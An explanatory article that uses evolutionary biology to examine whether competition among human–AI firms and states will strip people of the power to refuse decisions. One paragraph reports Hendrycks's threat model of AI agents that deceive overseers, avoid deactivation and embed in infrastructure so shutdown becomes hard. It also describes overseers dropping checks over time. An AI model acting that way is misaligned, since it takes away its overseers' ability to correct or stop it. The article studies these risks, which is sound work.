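# Competition between human–AI collectives and the subordination of their human members

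## What does it mean for a human–AI collective to subordinate its members?

A human–AI collective is a firm, state or alliance in which people and AI systems share the decisions and the work. These collectives compete for customers, territory or security, and some writers on AI governance expect this competition to favour those that give their human members the least say. Part of the worry comes from biology, where competition between groups of cells and between insect colonies favoured groups that kept their members from working against the whole. Whether competition will have the same effect on human organisations is an open question.

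Two hypothetical freight firms, Alder and Birch, license the same AI system, which plans routes and assigns loads. At Alder, a dispatcher who thinks a mountain road is unsafe tonight can refuse the route, and depot staff can halt the system if it starts sending trucks to the wrong place. At Birch, the system also sets shifts, monitors drivers and dismisses the slow ones, and nobody on the staff can refuse an instruction.

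Now suppose Birch delivers slightly faster and cheaper. It may take Alder's contracts one by one. Alder's managers may switch off the refusal button themselves as they lose contracts, or Birch may buy Alder and install its own settings. In each case, the freedom to refuse a route disappears from the trade, although nobody set out to end it. Birch's managers wanted punctual trucks, and Alder's wanted to keep their depots open. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls the risk of such harms "structural risk". He compares them to the urban sprawl and climate change brought by the combustion engine, for which it would make no sense to blame any one person.

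### Override, leverage and subordination

The members of Alder and Birch are the people in them, such as drivers, dispatchers and depot managers. A state's members are its citizens and officials. An alliance's members include states as well as people.

Alder and Birch differ in override. A collective overrides a member when it acts against that member's decision or refusal without the member's agreement. If the dispatcher rejects the mountain road, Alder holds the truck, while Birch sends it anyway. The two firms can still be equally integrated, where integration means how closely a collective coordinates its parts and how much those parts depend on one another. Alder could tie every truck and warehouse into one live schedule, as Birch does, and still honor its dispatcher's refusal.

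In biology, integration and override tend to occur together. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper on natural, artificial and hybrid forms of cognition, describes the major evolutionary transitions as the integration of once autonomous units, with mechanisms for coordination and for conflict suppression (anything that stops the parts of a group from gaining at the group's expense). But a freight firm can coordinate its people closely without overriding them, so evidence that close coordination is advantageous is not yet evidence that overriding people is.

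Alder's dispatcher holds a veto, a recognised power to stop or delay a decision of the collective. Managers can rewrite the rule that grants the veto, but the dispatchers' leverage makes them hesitate. Leverage is whatever members can withhold to make the collective heed them, such as labour, taxes, military service, information or their mere presence. Alder's dispatchers know which bridges ice over, and if they walk out, the trucks stop. If the AI system comes to predict the ice as well as they do, the veto might stay in the staff handbook for years, but the dispatchers would have very little leverage to defend it.

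Subordination is a lasting arrangement in which people remain in the collective but can no longer refuse, leave without severe hardship or change its course. A driver who is overruled by a foreman isn't subordinated in this sense if he can complain to the union and get the next week's schedule changed. By this definition, Birch's drivers are only partly subordinated while Alder is still hiring across the road. Once Birch has bought Alder and the other hauliers have copied Birch, the drivers have nowhere else to go, even if nothing inside Birch has changed. So whether a firm subordinates its staff depends partly on its rivals. Competition can spread the practice and also remove the alternatives to it. Citizens are less able to leave to begin with, since leaving a country is usually harder than leaving a job.

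Consent and legitimacy both bear on whether any of this is objectionable. Consent is agreement that a member could have refused or can withdraw. A driver who picks Birch over three other offers because it pays better has consented to Birch's terms. If every haulier offers those same terms, it is much less clear that the driver has consented. A collective has legitimacy when the people subject to its decisions believe it has the right to make them. People can believe this for poor reasons, so a workforce's contentment does not show that it still has a say.

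### Displacement and seizure of power

If Birch replaces its drivers with self-driving trucks, it has displaced them, whereas subordinated drivers would still be driving. Displacement is the starting point of the argument known as gradual disempowerment, which is that institutions have served people because they needed them, and may stop once machines do the work. But well before anyone loses a job, the possibility of displacement reduces the drivers' leverage, because a firm that could replace them has less reason to listen to them.

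Subordination also differs from a seizure of power by an AI, in which the AI system pursues its own goals and takes control away from the people who run the collective. Most of the evolutionary writing on AI is about this danger. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between companies and between militaries to favor AI agents that deceive their overseers, avoid deactivation and embed themselves in power grids and financial systems until switching them off becomes very hard. Birch's software, by contrast, does what Birch's owners pay for, and the drivers still lose their say. Making AI systems perfectly obedient to their owners would remove the danger Hendrycks describes without improving the drivers' position.

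Subordination also doesn't require people and machines to fuse into one organism. Birch, for example, is an ordinary company with a strict rota. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) takes the possibility of such a fusion seriously, and Rainey and Michael Hochberg returned to it in a 2025 opinion piece. The Santa Fe Institute summarises that piece as raising the prospect of humans as "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

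### Four premises

The argument that competition will lead to subordination has four premises.

1. Difference: collectives differ in how far they override their members.
2. Advantage: overriding members improves a collective's competitive performance.
3. Spread: the more successful arrangement spreads faster than people undo it.
4. No counterforce: nothing else, such as law or the departure of unwilling members, cancels the gain.

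If all four hold, a growing share of people will live and work in collectives that override them. As these people lose alternatives, they will become subordinate to the collectives.

The list resembles the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to AI systems: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants propagate at different rates. These conditions establish only that selection takes place, so the argument needs the advantage premise to specify which trait is favoured. If refusals by experienced dispatchers prevent enough crashes, for example, the same competition will favour Alder.

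An equation by the population geneticist George Price makes the spread premise more exact. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives its simplest form: the change in the average of a characteristic equals the covariance of that characteristic with relative fitness. That form is correct only if the characteristic passes on unchanged. If it can change along the way, the equation needs a correction term:

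Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is the percentage of a firm's decisions that its staff cannot refuse, z̄ is the average of z across the trade, and w is a firm's growth relative to the average firm. The covariance is positive if firms with higher z tend to grow faster. The second term is the average change in z within firms, weighted by w. It includes changes caused by strikes, reforms and court rulings.

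Growth alone changes a trade slowly, and modest reforms can offset it, as an invented example shows. Suppose Alder scores 20 for subordination and Birch 80, and the firms are equal in size, so the trade averages 50. In one year Birch grows by ten per cent and Alder not at all, which raises the size-weighted average to 51.4. If Birch's drivers also win back a few rights to refuse that year, and Birch's score falls to 77, the average ends at 49.9. The three-point fall more than cancels the effect of Birch's growth. Even if the drivers win nothing and Birch keeps its growth lead every year, it takes about 23 years to reach nine-tenths of the two firms' combined business.

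However, reform takes time, and people may not have enough of it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI systems in which people must keep restoring alignment (roughly, the systems continuing to act for human benefit). As the AI population grows, people's limited capacity to restore alignment is spread over more instances. Once AI systems can sustain their growth without human help, this dilution can eventually eliminate alignment. The model covers AI lineages, not firms or states, so it offers an analogy for the spread premise but doesn't support it. At Birch, similarly, a union with ten officers can contest only so many automated decisions a week, however many the software makes.

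The difference premise can fail, even though it looks like the safest of the four. If the vendor ships its system only with Birch's settings, every haulier overrides its staff from the first day, and competition between hauliers has no differences to select among. Staff would still lose the freedom to refuse, but the vendor would be the cause. Drivers quit and courts fine employers, so defenders of the no-counterforce premise have to show that the gain from override outweighs all such counterforces together.

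### Growth, imitation, elimination

Selection between collectives occurs when one way of organising spreads because the collectives that use it grow, are imitated, or eliminate others.

Birch grows when it wins a supermarket contract, opens four more depots and installs its own settings in each. A state can grow by drawing people in. About three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They moved to the state that overrode its citizens less, so growth does not inherently favour override.

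Imitation happens when Alder's managers copy Birch's rules. Japan's government did something similar when it studied European armies and introduced conscription in 1873. An arrangement can spread this way without any collective disappearing, which can make imitation much faster than growth. It can also be surprisingly slow. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggests that firms will copy a successful idea from one another. Another replies that W. Edwards Deming and others promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few companies took it up. Imitators can also copy the wrong thing. If Birch's advantage came from its route planning, Alder might copy the dismissals and gain nothing.

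Alder is eliminated if Birch buys it or if it goes bankrupt. Among states, the clearest case is annexation, as when Prussia absorbed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866. Elimination also removes the basis for comparison, because no firm remains whose accounts could show what a dispatcher's refusal cost.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe, who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, says that new technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it. He describes two routes, imitation and elimination. Once one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others must either adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

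### Who accepts the conclusion

Hendrycks comes closest to asserting outright that nothing counteracts the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. As AI agents become more skilled, he writes, companies and countries that resist doing so "will simply be outcompeted". The line comes from a scenario he labels fictional and speculative, in which overseers check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. He also proposes remedies, including institutions that encourage cooperation, so he does not regard the lack of a counterforce as fixed.

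Dafoe holds a conditional version of this view, which he calls value erosion. When competition is intense and upholding a human value reduces performance, decision-makers have an incentive to sacrifice that value. He names privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day candidates for erosion. The argument applies to a member's power to refuse only if that power reduces performance, which he does not claim to have shown.

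Yudkowsky rejects the spread premise, at least for corporations. He grants that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but argues that a firm's character depends heavily on its key officers, and that a spin-off inherits too little of that character for the effects of selection to accumulate over generations. Another reader replies that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if the winning variant already exists. This reply has some force here because Birch's settings are already available and don't need a long evolution to produce them.

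*The Selfish Machine*, an essay replying to Hendrycks, accepts that markets weed out unsuccessful AI systems but denies that the survivors must therefore be selfish, since natural selection comes in many forms and only some resemble the textbook case. The same doubt applies to the advantage premise, because a market can weed out weak freight firms without weeding out considerate ones.

*Cognition spaces* leaves open whether anything would counteract the subordination of a collective's human members. It warns that without constraints that align incentives and suppress conflict, people risk harmful dependence on AI or a loss of autonomy. It also argues that the long-run outcome will depend on whether institutions can supply such constraints.

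Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay of that name, presents a more optimistic view. Market incentives can line up with safety when it is clear who caused a harm and who must pay for it, as in aviation and self-driving cars. In social media, where this is unclear, they have not. This challenges both the advantage and no-counterforce premises, though the cases concern safety and not the right to refuse. A truck crash leaves wreckage and a claim for damages, but a dispatcher's loss of the power to refuse a route may leave no physical evidence or legal claim.

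## How did competition between groups suppress conflict within them in biology?

The comparison with biology rests on evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which once-independent units become parts of a new individual that reproduces and competes as a whole. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) give a practical test for such a transition, which is whether units that once reproduced independently now reproduce only within the larger individual. Cells met this test when they became parts of animal bodies.

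Cooperation among the parts of a body or colony needs explaining, because each part could often gain by not cooperating. A cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours do. A worker bee that lays her own eggs produces sons, even if the colony's other young go hungry. If nothing suppressed such behaviour, few bodies or colonies would last long.

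### Selection within and between groups

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts within and between groups at the same time. Within a group, free-riders take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so they tend to leave more offspring than cooperators. But groups with more cooperators tend to leave more offspring in total. Whether cooperation spreads depends on which effect is larger.

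Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. An animal's fitness, or number of offspring, is 1 plus twice the cooperators' share of its group, minus 0.5 if the animal is itself a cooperator.

| | 80% group | 20% group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
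| Offspring per free-rider | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 168 of 220 (76.4%) | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 186 of 350 (53.1%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, yet it rises from 50% to 53.1% in the whole population. This happens because the group with 80% cooperators has many more offspring, so most of the next generation comes from it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

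Price's equation, which earlier described the spread of override among freight firms, can separate the two effects. *The Price Equation Program* gives the version for groups:

Δp̄ = cov(wⱼ, pⱼ) + E(wⱼ·Δpⱼ)

Here Δp̄ is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population, and j labels a group. The cooperators' share of group j is pⱼ at the start and changes by Δpⱼ over one generation. The group's relative fitness, wⱼ, is its average number of offspring per member divided by the population's average. As with the firms, the covariance, cov, is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators grow faster, and E is the average over the groups.

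In the example, members of the 80% group average 2.2 offspring and members of the 20% group average 1.3. The population average is 1.75, so the relative fitnesses are 1.257 and 0.743. Selection between groups, measured by the covariance, adds 7.7 percentage points to the cooperators' share. Selection within groups, measured by the other term, subtracts 4.6, which leaves the 3.1-point rise.

If policing removes the 0.5 difference at no cost, each group produces as many offspring as before but spreads them evenly, so everyone in the 80% group has 2.2 and everyone in the 20% group has 1.3. The within-group term falls to zero, and the cooperators' share rises by the full 7.7 points to 57.7%.

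Policing matters much more over several generations. Without it, the cooperators' share peaks at about 58% in the third generation and drops below half by the sixth, because free-riders keep gaining inside the group that grows most. With policing, the share climbs towards 80%, as the group with 80% cooperators comes to make up nearly the whole population. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) reviews models of this tension between individual and group, and credits the mechanisms that resolve it with major transitions such as the origins of cells and multicellular life.

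Biologists also describe the process in terms of kinship. Cooperation spreads if r × b > c, where b is the benefit to the group, c is the cost to the cooperator and r is relatedness, roughly how much more alike group members are than random members of the population. In the example, the variance of cooperation between groups is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, so r is 0.36. With a benefit of 2, r × b is 0.72, which exceeds the cost of 0.5. According to *Price's equation made clear*, kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process, and the decades-long dispute between their supporters had little substance.

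### Mutual policing

The example takes policing for granted, but policing usually costs the individual who does it. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked why parasites did not destroy the first cells, when a replicating molecule that contributed nothing could outgrow its neighbours. His answer was a model in which each individual has two traits, selfishness and a tendency to police others. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes an individual's fitness as:

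w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The individual's investment in policing is a, its selfishness is z, and c and d are their respective costs. A bar marks the average in the local group. The first bracket is the vigour the individual has left after paying both costs. The next term is the individual's share of the group's resources: policing divides a fraction ā of them evenly, and members compete for the rest in proportion to their selfishness. The last bracket is the group's output, which unpoliced selfishness reduces.

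If selfishness carries no direct penalty for the individual and nobody polices, selfishness settles at 1 − r and fitness at r, where r is relatedness within the group. A group with a relatedness of 0.25 loses three-quarters of its potential to internal competition. Policing can spread from initial absence when r < 1 − c, where c is the loss of fitness from policing. If c is 0.2, for example, policing spreads in groups with a relatedness of 0.25 but not in groups with a relatedness of 0.9. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing them would prevent too little competition to make up for the fitness it uses.

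In Frank's account, strong or well-fed individuals do most of the policing because they lose relatively less by doing it, and small differences in resources can produce large differences in who polices. He also models domestication, in which a host controls the smaller organisms living in it. If the host stops them from competing with one another, they can do better only by helping the host do better. But this control may not evolve if the host doesn't benefit from it directly.

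Conflict within a group can be suppressed without creating a privileged class. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of reaching the next generation. A chromosome then gains nothing by competing with its partner, so its prospects depend on those of the whole organism. Some chromosomes do get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. Chromosomes have lost the ability to reproduce outside a cell, but their equal chances leave neither partner subordinate to the other.

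### Rivalry without policing

Competition between groups can also reduce conflict within them without any enforcement. Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler proposed a model of this in 2007 (abstract reproduced in Khan 2007, *Group selection & the bugs*). In the model, each individual divides its energy between a tug-of-war with other colonies over resources and a tug-of-war within its own colony over shares of what the colony wins. Selfish effort gets the individual a larger share but leaves the colony with less to divide.

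A stripped-down version with unrelated members shows how rivalry changes the balance. Suppose m groups of n individuals compete, and everyone has one unit of effort to divide. A group's winnings are proportional to its members' combined effort against other groups, and a member's slice is proportional to its selfish effort. At equilibrium, each individual devotes a share y of its effort to the group's contest:

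y = k / (n − 1 + k), where k = 1 − 1/m

When a pair has no rivals, its two members spend everything on fighting each other, so y, the share spent on competing with other groups, is zero. The share rises to a third when two pairs compete and to 47% when ten pairs compete. Competition has much less effect on large groups of strangers. With ten groups of ten, y is only about 9%.

Reeve and Hölldobler's full model adds relatedness. Cooperation increases with relatedness within the group and decreases with relatedness between rival groups. As in the simple version, cooperation also decreases with group size, although surveys of insects find the most elaborate cooperation in large colonies. Reeve and Hölldobler reconcile the model with the surveys by supposing that rich patches of habitat support larger and more numerous colonies, so that greater competition between colonies offsets the effect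 of size.

ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'* reports the researchers' conclusion that a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it functions like one organism, ultimately emerges from competition between groups. The support for this is suggestive, because the model reproduces four broad patterns that biologists had already observed, which is weaker evidence than successfully predicting something new. Members in the model can still act selfishly. They do so less while rival groups are present, and in the simple version they go back to fighting one another as soon as the rivals are gone.

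### Policing among honeybees

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In colonies with a queen, other workers usually eat these eggs. *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population*, a study of the Asian honeybee *Apis cerana*, cites earlier work in which workers' eggs accounted for less than 1% of the male brood.

Relatedness partly explains policing. On the scale that Frank uses, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/4, so it makes genetic sense to leave those sons alone. With ten mates, it is only 0.3. Policing benefits a worker genetically once n exceeds 2, provided that each worker's son removed makes room for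 one of the queen's. Honeybee queens mate with many more than two males.

By contrast, *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* estimates that about 85% of the males in its sample were sons of workers, although at least four of the five colonies had a living queen. Given the average relatedness in those colonies, workers had no clear reason to police one another. The two species differ in many ways besides relatedness, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. But *B. wilmattae* does show that an insect society can survive with a great deal of internal conflict.

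Relatedness is not the only possible cause of policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts it with efficiency, the idea that egg-laying by workers harms the whole colony, and argues that researchers had largely neglected this harm. A summary of that work, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), concludes that workers stop one another from laying eggs to make the colony more efficient, not purely because they are more closely related to the queen's offspring. If so, policing could evolve even in colonies where relatedness alone would not favour it.

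Honeybee workers have lost most of their chance to reproduce, and they have also lost the ability to leave and start a new colony. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) study species in which caste becomes irreversible early in development, so a future worker can never found a colony of her own. Her future therefore depends on her colony's.

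Twyman and Gardner then show that such a colony behaves, mathematically, like a single agent maximising its reproductive success. In their model one queen does all the reproducing, so selection acts only between colonies. The result holds whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits, although one of the six mathematical links requires the queen and workers to be related if workers have any influence. So a colony can act as a unit without the queen controlling it, and workers can jointly determine what it does while having no offspring. The model assumes that workers never reproduce, which is nearly true of the Asian honeybee but far from true of *Bombus wilmattae*.

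### Single-cell bottlenecks and germ lines

Animal bodies rely more on preventing genetic differences between their cells than on catching cells that cheat. Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg, a stage called the single-cell bottleneck, so all the cells in a body start with nearly the same genes.

Suppose that every group in the two-group example now grows from one founder, and that half the founders are cooperators. Half the groups then consist entirely of cooperators, who have 2.5 offspring each, and the rest entirely of free-riders, who have 1 each. The cooperators' share rises from 50% to 71.4% in one generation, without any policing, because free-riders have no cooperators in their own groups to exploit.

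New mutations reintroduce differences as the body grows, but the separation of germ line from body helps. Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, and only those cells can contribute to the next generation. A mutant liver cell might multiply within the liver, but its descendants will die with the animal. *Multicellularity in animals* describes bottlenecks and germ lines as mechanisms that shift selection from within groups to between them, where cheats do badly.

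The slime mould *Dictyostelium* develops without the bottleneck. It lives as single cells, which gather into one body when food runs out. Some become spores, while others die forming the stalk that holds the spores up. The cells may come from different lineages, so one lineage can cheat by leaving the stalk to the others and sending more of its own cells into the spores. *Multicellularity in animals* reviews evolution experiments in which these cheats spread when researchers forced selection to act within groups, whereas under natural conditions competition between whole organisms suppresses them.

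A slime mould cell can still feed and divide alone when food returns, but a liver cell can no longer function or reproduce independently. It depends on other organs for oxygen and food, can't leave the body, and will have no descendants outside it.

### Cancer as failed suppression

Cancer is the standard example of this arrangement breaking down. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes and criticises the evolutionary view of cancer, in which mutations disable the mechanisms that restrain growth and the mutant cells outcompete their neighbours. On this view, selection within the body favours cells that harm it, much as free-riders prosper in the two-group example.

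Competition between organisms favours bodies that hold this process back. Some defences stop abnormal cell division or remove the cells responsible, and others keep cells in their normal surroundings. Large, long-lived species seem to have additional genetic defences, as one would expect, since they must control more cells for longer. Bertolaso and Dieli note that cancer occurs on average less than once in a lifetime, although trillions of cells could start it. Suppression is very effective but incomplete, even in animals whose ancestors became multicellular hundreds of millions of years ago.

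A successful tumour usually kills its host and dies with it. There are rare exceptions, such as a cancer that spreads between dogs through mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years. This cancer has regained some of the independence that body cells lost.

But competition won by selfish cells may not be the main explanation for cancer. Bertolaso and Dieli point out that researchers have found it hard to demonstrate natural selection among precancerous cells, and that some stages of the disease have little to do with genetic change. A cell's behaviour also depends heavily on its surroundings, and some cancerous changes may be reversible. Perhaps the surrounding tissue sometimes fails first, and only then can mutant cells multiply. Bertolaso and Dieli think biologists will have to combine several incomplete explanations. Cancer is good evidence that bodies depend on restraining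 their cells, but weaker evidence that selfish cells always cause the disease.

### Shared genes and enforcement

Shared genes and enforcement hold groups together in different ways. A liver cell shares nearly all its genes with the animal's eggs or sperm, so the genes that restrain it can reach the next generation through them. A honeybee worker can also pass on her genes by raising her mother's offspring, though she shares fewer of her genes with them. In evolutionary terms, the reproduction of relatives makes up for the reproduction that the cell and the worker give up.

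Unrelated parts don't pass on shared genes through one another's reproduction, as relatives do, so enforcement matters more among them. Rainey calls a transition fraternal if it joins units of the same kind, as when cells formed bodies, and egalitarian if it joins different kinds, as when two free-living microbes merged to form the complex cell. He classes a possible merger of humans and AI as egalitarian. Many groups rely on both relatedness and enforcement. Honeybee workers, for example, are related but still police reproduction by eating one another's eggs. Colleagues in a firm are rarely related, so if the comparison applies to firms at all, firms must rely largely on enforcement.

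The biological and human cases also differ in which behavior is suppressed. Worker bees suppress one another's reproduction, and fair meiosis stops a chromosome from taking more than its share. A dispatcher who refuses to send a truck over a dangerous mountain road takes nothing from his colleagues and may save the firm a truck. Biology gives good reason to expect successful groups to restrain members who gain at the group's expense, but much less reason to expect them to override members who are trying to prevent a mistake.

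### The conditions for selection between groups

Competition can turn groups into individuals only under fairly demanding conditions. Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers imposed these conditions on bacteria that had no history of forming groups. They placed red and green strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* together in each of 60 wells on a plate. Every 48 hours they eliminated half the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. In one treatment they chose the survivors at random, and in the other they kept the communities closest to an equal mix of red and green, which looked yellow.

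Green cells grew faster than yellow cells, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every community in the random treatment. Yellow communities persisted where the researchers selected for them, because selection between communities counteracted the green cells' advantage within each community.

The wells separated the communities, so the success or failure of one did not simply spill over into the next. But groups can also be distinct without walls. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* studies altruists in colonies that form without imposed boundaries. Selection within those colonies tended to work against the altruists, and only selection between colonies could offset this. If individuals move freely enough to blur the colonies together, there are no longer distinct groups for selection to act on.

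Groups must also reproduce and pass on their traits to new groups. In the two-group example, the groups only grow, and a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. *The role of the ecological scaffold* distinguishes this from cases in which fitness reflects a group's ability to reproduce as a group, as in an evolutionary transition. An animal's young resemble it because they grow from its germ cells. In the bacterial experiment, however, each new community began with a sample of about 100 cells, so chance could change the mix of colours. Rainey predicts, though the experiment did not show, that continued selection will favour interactions between the strains that make the copying more reliable.

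Finally, groups have to differ enough from one another. A common rule of thumb is that variation between groups must exceed variation within them, though the threshold depends on how much cooperation helps the group and harms the cooperator. In the two-group example, the cooperators' share grows as long as the variance between groups is more than a third of the average variance within them. If members mix until both groups contain 50% cooperators, the between-group term disappears and the cooperators' share falls to 42.9% in one generation.

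In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) argues that groups will look designed to maximise their own fitness, as individual organisms do, only if something almost completely abolishes selection within them, such as genetic identity or the repression of competition among their members. Otherwise, selection may still favour traits that harm the group, even while groups are competing.

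## Do firms, states and alliances face selection of that kind?

Firms, states and alliances compete, and some of them disappear, but they rarely produce offspring the way honeybee colonies do. When a colony swarms, the old queen leaves with part of the workforce and a daughter takes over the hive, so one colony becomes two related ones. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters, and about whether AI could remove it.

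### The case for a human–AI individual

Paul Rainey, whose bacterial experiment imposed selection on communities, has made the fullest case that people and AI could form a new evolutionary individual, but in 2023 he did not propose a firm or a state as that individual. Rainey accepts that one society can expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, where no society reproduces in the process. A regime could in theory force societies to behave like bee colonies by assigning people to groups, forbidding migration between them and splitting each group that reached a target. He thinks this arrangement would collapse without permanent outside enforcement, because each person would gain by breaking the group's burdensome rules.

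Rainey thinks a person and an AI device could evolve as a unit. Suppose the law required everyone to carry such a device, and required parents to copy its contents to their child's. The devices would come to differ as they learned from their owners, and pairs that raised more children would pass on more copies of their algorithms. The pairs would then meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without any change to the human genome. Rainey expects person and device to grow more dependent on each other until the law is no longer needed. He also worries that a state or a religious group could alter what the devices pass on.

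The 2025 opinion piece by Rainey and Hochberg describes something much larger. In its opening, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine a single AI system spread through the world's institutions, which never replicates but persists, coordinates people and modifies its own code. Competitive and economic pressures could favour such a system without anyone designing the outcome. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, including AI's influence on who finds a partner, a job or a school place. In one future they consider, people supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. Hochberg comments that in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy, yet more complex and stable forms resulted. That is true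 of cells, but people, unlike cells, have wishes that such a change could frustrate.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, states the conditions more strictly. Human–AI composites must vary, they must reproduce as composites, and their offspring must inherit the features that made the parents succeed. He considers three routes:

- A persistent AI system shapes human affairs but leaves no descendants.
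- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then enter partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI from their parents, as in the example of the copied devices.

By this test, the worldwide system described in the 2025 piece is not an evolutionary individual. Rainey argues that persistent systems in general can change which people do well, but that they remain largely outside full Darwinian individuality if the composite does not reproduce. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for such individuality.

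The 2026 paper also applies the argument to firms. Businesses vary and compete, but don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests this could change if a business stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures in a portable AI system. The business could copy the system to a new place, where the copy would recruit people and produce a second business much like the first. Markets would then favour businesses that reliably produce descendants resembling themselves. He thinks such businesses would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the system.

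This would be a reason for override unrelated to whether the trucks run on time. An independent-minded dispatcher makes Birch's new depot run differently from its old one, which makes the copy less exact. But an exact copy is only an advantage if the original was good. If dispatchers' refusals are part of what made it good, a system that selects for compliance will produce exact copies of a worse firm. Rainey states the inference in one sentence, with no model and no example of a firm that has reproduced this way.

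If a human–AI individual did form, people might not be in charge of it. Rainey cites the complex cell as a precedent, which formed when two microbes merged. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. He writes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that started the transition will end up in control. The precedent shows that a partner can end up subordinate, but we can't infer from it how likely people are to. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey does not predict that the transition will happen.

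Others are extending the proposal. Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas about how business structures could support this kind of evolution. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt treats replicating organisations as the possible new individual and notes that it is still unclear how people and AI lineages would come under such a dynamic. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a composite that evolved as a unit would not necessarily think as one.

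### Size, specialisation and inseparability

Yohay Carmel, an environmental scientist, finds the transition in whole societies by measuring how they changed over 12,000 years. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) tracks the size of the largest political unit, the number of occupations in it, and inseparability, meaning that members can no longer split off and survive in complete isolation. All three increase in known biological transitions.

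So do human societies. Palaeolithic people lived in bands of about 25 to 40, with perhaps two to four distinct roles. Over five thousand years ago, the Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 90,000 people, including its hinterland, and more than ten crafts. The Persian empire passed ten million people some 2,500 years ago, and China passed a billion in 1982. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists 5,412 occupations. Carmel judges that inseparability has been nearly complete since the first cities, and hypothesizes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality. His method favours finding an upward trend, because he records each new high and leaves out the declines in between.

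Inseparability is the criterion closest to subordination, but people can be inseparable without being subordinated. Carmel's criterion concerns leaving human society altogether, whereas people are subordinated to a particular collective. A driver who couldn't survive alone in a forest can still leave Birch for Alder, and modern citizens can depend wholly on one another and still vote out their government.

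Carmel predicts that society's control over its members will rise as the transition proceeds, and fall only suddenly, through collapse. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, traces this idea to Victorian writers such as Herbert Spencer, and cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities managed without much control from above. Nejad Kourki wants the prediction held to a high standard of evidence, because people who believe that losing their autonomy is inevitable may stop resisting, and so help make the prediction true. He doesn't claim that it will fail.

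His main objection is that a group's members can come to depend on one another without the group itself reproducing. Rome's bakers, soldiers and grain shippers relied on one another, but Rome did not produce offspring states that competed to produce more of their own.

### Persistence, growth and reproduction

The biologist Daniel McShea shows the importance of reproduction most clearly. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), he distinguishes three modes of selection. In persistence mode, the winner is whatever lasts, such as a microbe that survives bad conditions inside a cyst. In growth mode, the winner gets bigger. One clone of aspen trees can spread across a hillside faster than another and displace it, without either producing a seed. In reproductive mode, the winner leaves more offspring.

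A haulier whose large cash reserves carry it through a recession wins by persistence. Birch wins by growth when it opens depots. It would reproduce only if it started separate firms that could succeed or fail independently and start firms of their own.

McShea argues that only reproduction builds the complex adaptations of a true individual, such as an eye or the division of labour in a termite colony. Producing many offspring tests many variations at once, and each generation starts from the previous one's successes. Growth mostly produces more of what already exists. He thinks human societies evolve mainly by persistence and growth, and that even this happens slowly.

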